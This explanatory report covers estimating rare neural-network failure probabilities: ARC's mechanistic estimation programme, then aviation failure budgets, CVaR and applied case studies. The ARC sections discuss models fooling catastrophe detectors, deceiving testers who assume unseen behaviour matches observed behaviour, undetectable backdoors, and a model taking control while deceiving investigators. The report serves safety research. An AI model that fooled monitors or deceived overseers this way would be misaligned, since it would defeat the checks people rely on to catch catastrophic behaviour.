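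ARC's longer-term plan for a detector that the model can fool is anomaly detection. A second program $A$ outputs 1 when the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason, for example because the model chose its action to look harmless. Training would then minimise

$$E_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big],$$

so the model would have to avoid both catastrophes and suspicious reassurance. This requires an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, which is as hard to obtain as the estimate itself.

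Readers also asked why developers should not just have the weaker model monitor outputs during use, which would avoid estimating tiny probabilities if the monitor took little enough compute. The author replied that there may be no safe action to fall back on when the monitor raises an alarm, and that monitoring does not produce a model that is itself unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One reader accepted the point about fallback actions but noted that both approaches need a detector that the model cannot fool. Where a safe fallback exists, monitoring has a clear practical advantage because it only has to judge outputs that occur. However, it must catch nearly every catastrophe, whereas the estimation scheme could in theory work with a detector that misses almost all of them.

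Another reader pointed out that certified bounds already carry information through a network layer by layer, and that they quickly become very loose. The author answered that ARC wants a best guess, which does not have to allow for the worst possible combination of errors. He conceded that it is hard to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially after training has pushed it down. Training may lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without changing the real probability.

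A detector that reasons at length also makes the calculation much harder. If the weaker model writes thousands of tokens before it reaches a verdict, the combined network is thousands of times deeper, and each token is chosen in an abrupt step that smooth approximations handle badly. The author hoped that the estimate would stay stable because the reasoning itself is stable, but had no method to show this.

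### Does computational hardness rule this out?

Computing a failure probability can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so if the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, no practical method can be accurate for every network. ARC accepts this and aims for estimates that are reasonable given what we know about where the network came from.

Consider a formula with five variables and three clauses of three terms each:

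$$(x_1\text{ or not }x_3\text{ or }x_4)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not }x_2\text{ or }x_3\text{ or not }x_5)\ \text{and}\ (x_2\text{ or not }x_4\text{ or }x_5).$$

Each clause is true with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives $(7/8)^3=0.67$, but the true probability is 20/32, or 0.625. For formulas with hundreds of variables, nobody can count the solutions in general, but the independent estimate is correct on average over random formulas.

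We can improve the estimate by using visible structure. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and never with "not" in front. It is true half the time, and all 20 clauses are then satisfied. Accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. The Alignment Research Center also describes a method that uses the overall balance between plain and negated terms, and one that uses linear regression to combine the adjustments for all variables. The regression has a lower average error but can produce probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

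A trained network is very different from a random one, so the average over random networks would be a poor estimate for it. ARC argues that training produced the network with a limited amount of computation, so any dangerous structure it created must have left traces in the training process, which a second process running alongside could record. ARC hopes to start with the estimate for a random network and update it at every training step.

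This answers the hardness objection only for people who have the training record. Someone who has only the finished weights may have a network with one of the undetectable backdoors that Wurm describes. Hilton says that an estimator may need advice identifying the backdoor, and that without that advice the estimate can be completely wrong.

### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, ARC stated these hopes as a more definite conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network, or any other program, with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$, where $c$ and $x$ are strings of random bits. ARC calls $c$ the context, and the task is to estimate the average output over all $x$ for a given $c$. Realistic inputs fit this form if the first part of the program is a network that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals.

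According to the Alignment Research Center, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G_M$ with the following property. For all parameters $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, longer than $\theta$ by at most a constant factor, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$:

1. $G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$ takes at most a constant times as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies
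$$E_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of plain sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Sampling therefore meets the first two conditions, and without the third, the principle would be almost trivial.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The ban covers the network, its parts, and anything else computed from it. Suppose a network takes 100 random bits, and an explanation of the network suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must give $100/2^{100}$, or about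 $8\times10^{-29}$, because there is no reason to assume that the other inputs also give 1. If the output really is always 1, the explanation has to show why. The ban is meant to protect against deception, since a model that passes 100 tests may be exploiting the testers' assumption that its other behaviour is similar.

The explanation is a string of data that the estimator uses. It may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if the estimator had only one question to answer. An explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for every possible context, so it has to contain information that is useful across contexts.

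The case for the principle is that any regular deviation from a naive estimate must have a cause. Suppose a program outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, but a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. There are two kinds of cause to consider:

- Different parts of the program may reuse the same input. For example, "$x_1$ and $x_2$, and also $x_2$ and $x_3$" is true with probability 1/8, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16. An explanation can point to the shared $x_2$.
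- The output may depend on only 10 of the input bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but once the explanation identifies the 10 bits, the estimator can check every combination.

If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, the mechanistic estimate is just slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, but this is not part of the principle.

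A guarantee that an explanation exists is little use if nobody can find the explanation. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that uses the same random choices, takes about as long, and produces an explanation of the resulting network. The error is then averaged over training runs as well as contexts, so one unlucky run could still have a poor estimate. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

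### The counterexample of December 2026

During 2026, ARC researchers spent about six months on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. They measured this by the cumulative squared error, which adds up the squared errors for budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. With variance $\sigma^2$, plain sampling gives

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots\Big),$$

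which grows without limit. For the sum to be finite, the error has to shrink a little faster than one over the number of runs. The gain is roughly logarithmic, and the natural logarithm only rises from 14 for a million runs to 21 for a billion.

On 4 December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported achieving this gain for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and the result of multiplying and summing large random tables of numbers. They also reported it for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, where it holds for any choice of operations, not just random ones.

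The method for formulas builds on *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026). The method adds one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information that matters most for the remaining clauses. Random formulas need no explanation $\pi$ because they have no hidden structure to point out. This makes them easier than trained networks in the respect that matters most for safety.

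The same note of 4 December announced that the stronger conjecture fails in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and the researchers verified it in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The construction sends inputs through long chains of random tables and uses the fact that separate paths tend to meet. Strictly, the counterexample disproves only a version that counts how often an estimator looks up values in a random table. Extending the disproof to the main conjecture, which counts all computation, may require an assumption about computational hardness, but the researchers consider that conjecture very likely false.

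The matching sampling principle only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling, so a problem on which they cannot do better does not contradict it. The researchers see the result as only a small setback for the principle and for their wider programme.

Hilton and colleagues lost a possible substitute for the missing definition of "mechanistic". If some mechanistic estimator always beat sampling, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for any estimator that did so, which is a purely mathematical goal. The substitute was imperfect, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve the same gain without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now think spending about a person-year on the conjecture was a mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it.

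### What exists for trained networks

Cumulant propagation, the strongest result on networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies to random weights. ARC compares it to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network has random weights before training starts. The missing step is a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. One idea is for the explanation to specify a more structured distribution and treat the trained weights as a random draw from it.

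The closest attempt so far deals with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Because cumulant propagation does not suit trained weights, the method in *Competing with sampling* approximates the network's final sum by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation stores the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes it can learn alongside training. Each cumulant is then an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the method has enough time to approximate this infinite sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to skip the negligible terms as of November 2025.

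Importance sampling still did best on small trained transformers. One reason, according to Hilton, is that a trained model contains a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator has to find all of it.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that the centre cannot yet explain even the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Researchers only partly understand one of these models, which has 432 parameters. Christiano's standard is demanding because an explanation has to capture everything the network has learned. But a partial explanation could miss the rare behaviour that the estimate is supposed to reveal.

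Estimators for trained networks would also not be enough. Winer lists other things that are missing, including a way to handle real inputs that we know only through examples, and a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good. Real inputs are difficult for a mechanistic method because learning their distribution from examples means assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Christiano wants to use ordinary machine learning to learn facts about the world, and to use the mechanistic method only to deduce how the network behaves given those facts.

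If it worked, the estimator could also run while a model is in use. Christiano suggests using it to estimate the probability that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model can also deceive the investigators.

The programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which for a neural network means training it. He gives this second assumption less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that this will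 become clear within 6 to 12 months.

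## What can these numbers support in high-stakes decisions?

An estimated failure probability can support a high-stakes decision when ordinary testing can check it, or when every plausible value would lead to the same decision. It can also help compare designs that face the same inputs. It cannot show on its own that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours, the kind of limit used in aviation for catastrophic failures.

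### From one decision to a fleet

If a network fails with probability $p$ on each decision, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ decisions is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx1-e^{-pn}.$$

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 delivery drones each make 100 collision-avoidance decisions a day, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The fleet makes 100,000 decisions a day, so the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% on any given day and 95% over 30 days. To keep that chance below 1% for a year, the failure probability would have to be below about one in 3.6 billion per decision.

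The formula is unreliable when failures share a cause. Suppose the drones fail only in freezing fog, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes them fail on one decision in 10,000. The average failure probability is still one in a million, and the fleet averages three failures per 30 days. But the chance of at least one failure in 30 days is only 26%, because the failures come together, about ten on each foggy day. Ten or more failures on one day would happen about twice a year, whereas with independent failures this would practically never happen. An operator who can handle one crash at a time, but not ten, would badly underestimate the risk by using the formula.

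A flaw in the network has a similar effect because every drone runs the same weights. If one drone fails on a certain kind of input, the others will fail on it too.

### Failure budgets

A failure budget sets how often each part of a system may fail, based on how much harm people will accept. The best-known one is for airliners. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, sets lower limits on failure rates when the effects are more serious.

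| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

The figure for catastrophic failures comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s:

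1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gives $10^{-7}$ per hour.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have at most 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, so each one could have a hundredth of that, or $10^{-9}$.

To apply this budget to a network, we have to convert it into a probability per use. A network that gives advice once per second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. Its inputs barely change from one second to the next, so its failures are not independent. It therefore makes more sense to estimate the probability of failure for a whole encounter or landing than to divide the budget equally among decisions, which would allow about $3\times10^{-13}$ for each. If a risk exists only during landing, the FAA does not let manufacturers average it over the rest of the flight. A landing network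 that could cause a catastrophe on its own would therefore have a budget of about $10^{-9}$ per flight.

Ordinary testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), safety checks on a neural network often consist of measuring its performance on data held back from training. If 10,000 test landings contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.03%, which is 300,000 times the allowed rate.

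### Which methods can reach the budget?

| Method | Rarest failures with a successful check | Main obstacle at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | No lower limit | Works only for small networks with very few random inputs |
| Plain sampling | No lower limit, given enough samples | Needs 3 billion samples without a failure |
| Importance sampling | About $10^{-9}$, for simple events in language models | Can miss a failure region |
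| Multilevel splitting | $10^{-12}$, on a linear model | Can lose a failure region at an early level |
| Extreme value extrapolation | About $10^{-4}$, from 100,000 samples | Assumes that the tail continues smoothly |
| Gaussian moment matching | Already 45 times too low at 0.24% in the two-input example | The far tail is rarely Gaussian |
| Cumulant propagation | About $2\times10^{-6}$ | Works well only on wide, shallow networks with random weights |
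| Certified bounds | Usually a few percent | Too many undecided boxes |

Only importance sampling and splitting come close to the aviation budget on trained networks of realistic size. The importance sampling figure comes from Yang and colleagues, whose method for checking estimates does not work for most safety failures.

In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the risk of missing a failure region. They first search for the region, then fit a flexible proposal distribution to it, with a constraint that keeps the variance of the estimate finite. They warn that finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples. All the methods in the table also depend on the input distribution, which is least certain in the tail.

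### From a wrong output to harm

The aviation budget covers failures of the whole system, and a network's error may not cause one. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studies an aircraft that uses a network to estimate its position from camera images as it taxis along a runway. In some places the network's error was large enough to count as unsafe, yet the aircraft stayed on a safe path, apparently because the planning software could tolerate the error. Counting the network's errors as failures would overstate the risk there.

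Feedback can also make an error more harmful than it seems in a test of the network alone. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained networks to control a simulated robot arm from human demonstrations, with random noise added to the measured position of the object. In the demonstrations, the arm moves towards the object, so the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is. The networks learned to combine this clue with the noisy reading and gave the reading a weight of

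$$w=\frac{V}{V+s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $V$ the error variance of the clue. With noise of 12 mm, one type of network gave the reading a weight of about 0.25 when picking up a can. On recorded arm positions, a sensor error of 10 mm would therefore shift the estimated position of the can by only 2.5 mm.

This protection did not last once the network controlled the arm. The arm's position then resulted from the network's earlier movements, so it contained the same sensor error and was no longer an independent clue. In all 15 networks that passed the study's checks, a constant sensor error shifted the arm's aim by more than the weight predicted. Errors that change randomly between readings do less damage because they partly average out. Both kinds of error can have the same distribution for a single reading, so predicting the behaviour of a system with feedback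 requires an input distribution that also describes how the errors are related over time.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that a drone's planning and control software usually doesn't account for the uncertainty of the vision software that feeds it, and that nobody has a general way to express the uncertainty of the whole system's output.

Backups are the usual way to meet a strict budget with imperfect parts. Suppose a network gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 flight hours, and a separate backup fails to correct it in one case out of 100,000. If the two are independent, the combination fails at the budgeted rate:

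$$10^{-4}\times10^{-5}=10^{-9}\text{ per hour}.$$

Testers could check both figures by running the network for 30,000 simulated flight hours and the backup on 300,000 dangerous cases, with no failures in either test. But suppose that 1% of the dangerous advice comes from a camera fault that also disables the backup. The combined failure rate is then about $10^{-6}$, a thousand times the allowed rate. A second copy of the same network would be an even worse backup, since it would give the same wrong answer to the same input.

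The FAA guards against this by treating any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The guidance lists design errors and sensors that supply several systems among the possible shared causes.

### Failure probability, VaR or CVaR?

A failure probability is the best summary when there is a natural threshold and all outcomes beyond it are about equally harmful, as with a collision between two aircraft. VaR suits decisions about capacity, such as how much money a bank must hold to cover its losses on 99% of days. CVaR is better when the harm keeps growing beyond the threshold, as financial losses do, because it takes into account how large the worst outcomes are.

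CVaR can separate cases that have the same failure rate. Kishida's digit classifier made no errors on uniform or normal inputs, but its average margin over the best wrong answer in the worst fifth of inputs was 6.45 for the uniform distribution and 4.28 for the normal. CVaR and failure rate can also rank cases differently. The network made more errors on power-law inputs than on lognormal ones, but its average margin in the worst fifth was slightly larger for the power law.

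The choice of tail probability matters as much as the choice of summary. Suppose the output in the two-input example also jumps to 100 for one input in a million. The 99% CVaR rises only from 3.78 to 3.79, because these inputs make up one ten-thousandth of the worst 1%. If we average over the worst one in 100,000 inputs instead, the CVaR rises from 6.3 to about 16. Rare extreme outputs therefore have a noticeable effect on CVaR only if they make up a substantial part of the chosen tail. Kishida recommends choosing a tail probability that one can tolerate, allowing for the amount of data behind the input distribution, and then checking the CVaR on data held back from the analysis.

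### How many samples does CVaR need?

The simplest way to estimate the CVaR of a network's output is to run the network on $n$ random inputs, find the sampled VaR $\hat v$, and add the average excess over it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\hat v+\frac1{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(y_i-\hat v,\,0).$$

Only about $n\alpha$ samples contribute to the sum. In the two-input example, reducing the standard error to 1% of the CVaR takes about 29,000 samples at the 99% level and about 130,000 at the 99.9% level. With the heavy-tailed inputs from the comparison of input distributions, it takes about 400,000 samples at the 99% level because a few very large outputs dominate the average.

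*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives guarantees for a finite number of samples. If the output has a finite variance, the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$8\exp(-c\,n\,\alpha^2\epsilon^2),$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the distribution. Making the tail ten times smaller can therefore require 100 times as many samples for the same guarantee, although in the two-input example the actual increase is less than fivefold. The guarantee is weaker still for tails so heavy that the variance is infinite.

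Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed, as it does for failure probabilities. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses importance sampling in the search for the decision with the lowest conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), so that the algorithm draws its samples from the tail.

Another option is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to all the outputs above a lower threshold $u$. If a fraction $q$ of the samples exceeds $u$, and the fit has scale $\sigma$ and shape $\gamma$ below 1, then

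$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\left[1+\frac{(q/\alpha)^\gamma-1}{\gamma}\right].$$

For $\gamma=0$ this becomes $u+\sigma\,[1+\ln(q/\alpha)]$. In the two-input example, the output exceeds 3.31 for 1% of inputs, by 0.47 on average. An exponential tail gives a 99.9% CVaR of $3.31+0.47\times(1+\ln10)=4.86$, 2% above the true value of 4.76. The estimate uses ten times as many samples as the worst 0.1% contains, but it is accurate only if the fitted curve continues to match the tail.

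### Training a network on its worst outcomes

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this estimator to train a network that limits financial losses. A bank has sold an option that lets the buyer purchase a share for 140 in 63 trading days. The share now costs 100. Each day, the network sets how many shares the bank should hold to offset what the bank may owe. The simulated share price moves randomly each day and also jumps about once in ten years, typically by about half its value.

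Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained the network to minimise the 99.9% CVaR of the bank's final loss. The simple estimator relies on very few cases, since 1,000 simulated price paths contain on average one in the worst 0.1%. They compared it with the Pareto estimator, and used the simple one whenever a statistical test rejected the Pareto fit. The Pareto formula changes smoothly with the losses as long as the threshold stays fixed, so they could calculate its gradient for all the network's weights at once.

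| Loss | Simple estimator | Pareto estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 100,000 ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Largest, 100,000 ordinary paths | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Average, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Exceeded on 5% of extreme paths | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Largest, 3,000 extreme paths | 114.3 | 84.4 |

The extreme paths are the 0.1% of paths on which the option would cost the bank the most if it held no shares. The Pareto estimator reduced the average loss on these paths by 43%, and its advantage persisted when the training set shrank from 400,000 paths to 50,000. But both versions reached about the same 99.9% CVaR after roughly 20 rounds of training. The network's worst losses may occur on other paths, so a large improvement on the extreme paths does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

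The results from the two test sets are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the ordinary paths should be extreme, and with the simple estimator about five of those should produce losses above 49, so it is surprising that the largest loss on the ordinary paths was only 50.1. The study compares two ways of training on CVaR, so it does not show how much either improves on training for the average loss. The prices were simulated, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin report no decision about real investments.

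Developers can also train a network on tail estimates calculated from its weights, as in mechanistic distillation, but no one has shown that this reduces rare failures in a deployed system.

### Aircraft landing, cancer tests and earthquakes

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether to approve a landing controller, reject it or continue testing. The controllers steer a simplified simulated aircraft from random starting conditions through random disturbances. A landing counts as safe only if the position, speed, angle and contact of both landing legs are within their limits. After each test, the method updates a probability distribution over the controller's true success rate. It approves the controller once there is a high enough probability that this rate meets the requirement.

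Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 are both 100% success rates, but they justify very different decisions. If we initially treat every success rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is above 95% is 43% after ten safe landings and more than 99.99% after 200. Even after 200, the probability that the true rate is above 99.9% is only 18%. The controllers were simulated, and Jiang and Yang stress that a controller's reliability can be very different under other operating conditions.

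In *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature*, Pescatore, Milliken and colleagues (2025) tested how measurement errors affect an algorithm that combines the levels of five substances in the blood into a score for early pancreatic cancer. Repeated laboratory tests showed how much the measurement of each level varies. For each of 738 blood samples, they simulated 1,000 versions with random errors of that size, recalculated the score, and checked whether it crossed the cutoff between a negative and a positive result.

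The result never changed for 695 of the samples (94.1%). For 17 samples (2.3%), it changed in more than 20% of the versions, and the uncertain scores lay close to the cutoff. When a result stays the same in all 1,000 versions, the probability of a change is probably below 0.3%, which is weaker than the 100% certainty that Pescatore and colleagues report. A consistent result can also be wrong. In earlier studies, the test missed more than a fifth of early cancers, so measurement noise is probably not its main weakness. Pescatore and colleagues work for the company that developed the test. Their study supported its technical validation and did not inform any patient's treatment.

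*A Video-Based Measurement Framework for Chewing-Event Detection* found that small errors in the measured positions of points on a face usually changed the predicted probability of chewing very little. The median spread in that probability was 0.0006, but the average was 0.016, almost 30 times as large, because a few moments were very sensitive to noise. Chewing detection is a much less critical task than many medical or engineering decisions, but an average over all inputs can also hide the cases that a doctor or engineer should examine again.

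*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* notes that laboratories have no single framework for calculating the uncertainty of machine-learning results. It recommends explaining how the remaining uncertainty affects the intended medical use, instead of reporting one unexplained number.

*An engineering-informed voting ensemble framework for rapid seismic risk screening* tests a group of models that vote on whether a concrete building is safe in an earthquake. The inputs include the expected shaking, the number of storeys and the year of construction. The models flag a building as unsafe once its estimated probability of being unsafe reaches 40%, so they tend to class doubtful cases as unsafe. Random noise equal to 1% of each input's range left 91.8% of the predictions unchanged, and 10% noise left 84.5% unchanged. These two figures measure how stable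 the screening is, not the probability of collapse, so they can help an engineer decide which survey data to check again, but not how much to strengthen a building.

### Are very small probabilities false precision?

Critics of very small failure probabilities argue that nobody can check them. Airlines operate about 40 million flights a year. If these flights average two hours, the whole industry would need about 37 years without a particular failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure's rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour, and a single aircraft type would need far longer.

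The FAA accepts much of this criticism. It states in its guidance that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. A calculated rate below $10^{-9}$ does not satisfy the requirement if experience shows that the failure can happen. If a manufacturer cannot confirm an important assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

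The criticism applies even more strongly to neural networks. The FAA intends its figures for hazards that can be managed statistically, such as parts that wear out at a known rate, but a network's wrong answer is closer to a design error. For complex electronics and software, the guidance adds checks on how engineers wrote, implemented and verified the requirements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* points out that these checks do not directly apply to a network, because it learns its behaviour from data rather than from an engineer's specification.

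Supporters of the calculations can point to aviation's fatal accident rate, which is within a factor of 10 to 100 of the $10^{-9}$ target, according to the same paper. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, together with backups and engineering judgement, have been acceptably safe. This record supports the whole approach but does not show that any individual calculation was accurate.

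Comparisons between designs can be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. Suppose an engineer is choosing between the network in the two-input example and a cheaper one that uses only the first sensor and computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. With independent normal inputs, the first fails with probability 0.24% and the second with probability 2.3%. If the inputs are correlated but still jointly normal, the first network's failure probability can range from 0.006% to 2.3%, but it never exceeds the second's. The engineer can therefore choose the two-sensor design without knowing the correlation. Only a more unusual form of dependence could reverse the ranking, by raising the first network's failure probability to as much as 4.6%.

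The calculations can also show where to improve a system. In the network-and-backup example, making the network ten times more reliable would still leave a failure rate of about $10^{-7}$ if 1% of its errors came from the shared camera. Giving the backup its own camera could bring the rate close to $10^{-9}$. The shared camera would remain the weakest point even if the 1% estimate were ten times too high.

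When there isn't enough data on a new kind of system to confirm the assumptions, the FAA allows manufacturers to start with extra safety margins and relax them as evidence from flights accumulates. For example, a manufacturer might inspect a part more often than the calculation requires at first, and less often later.
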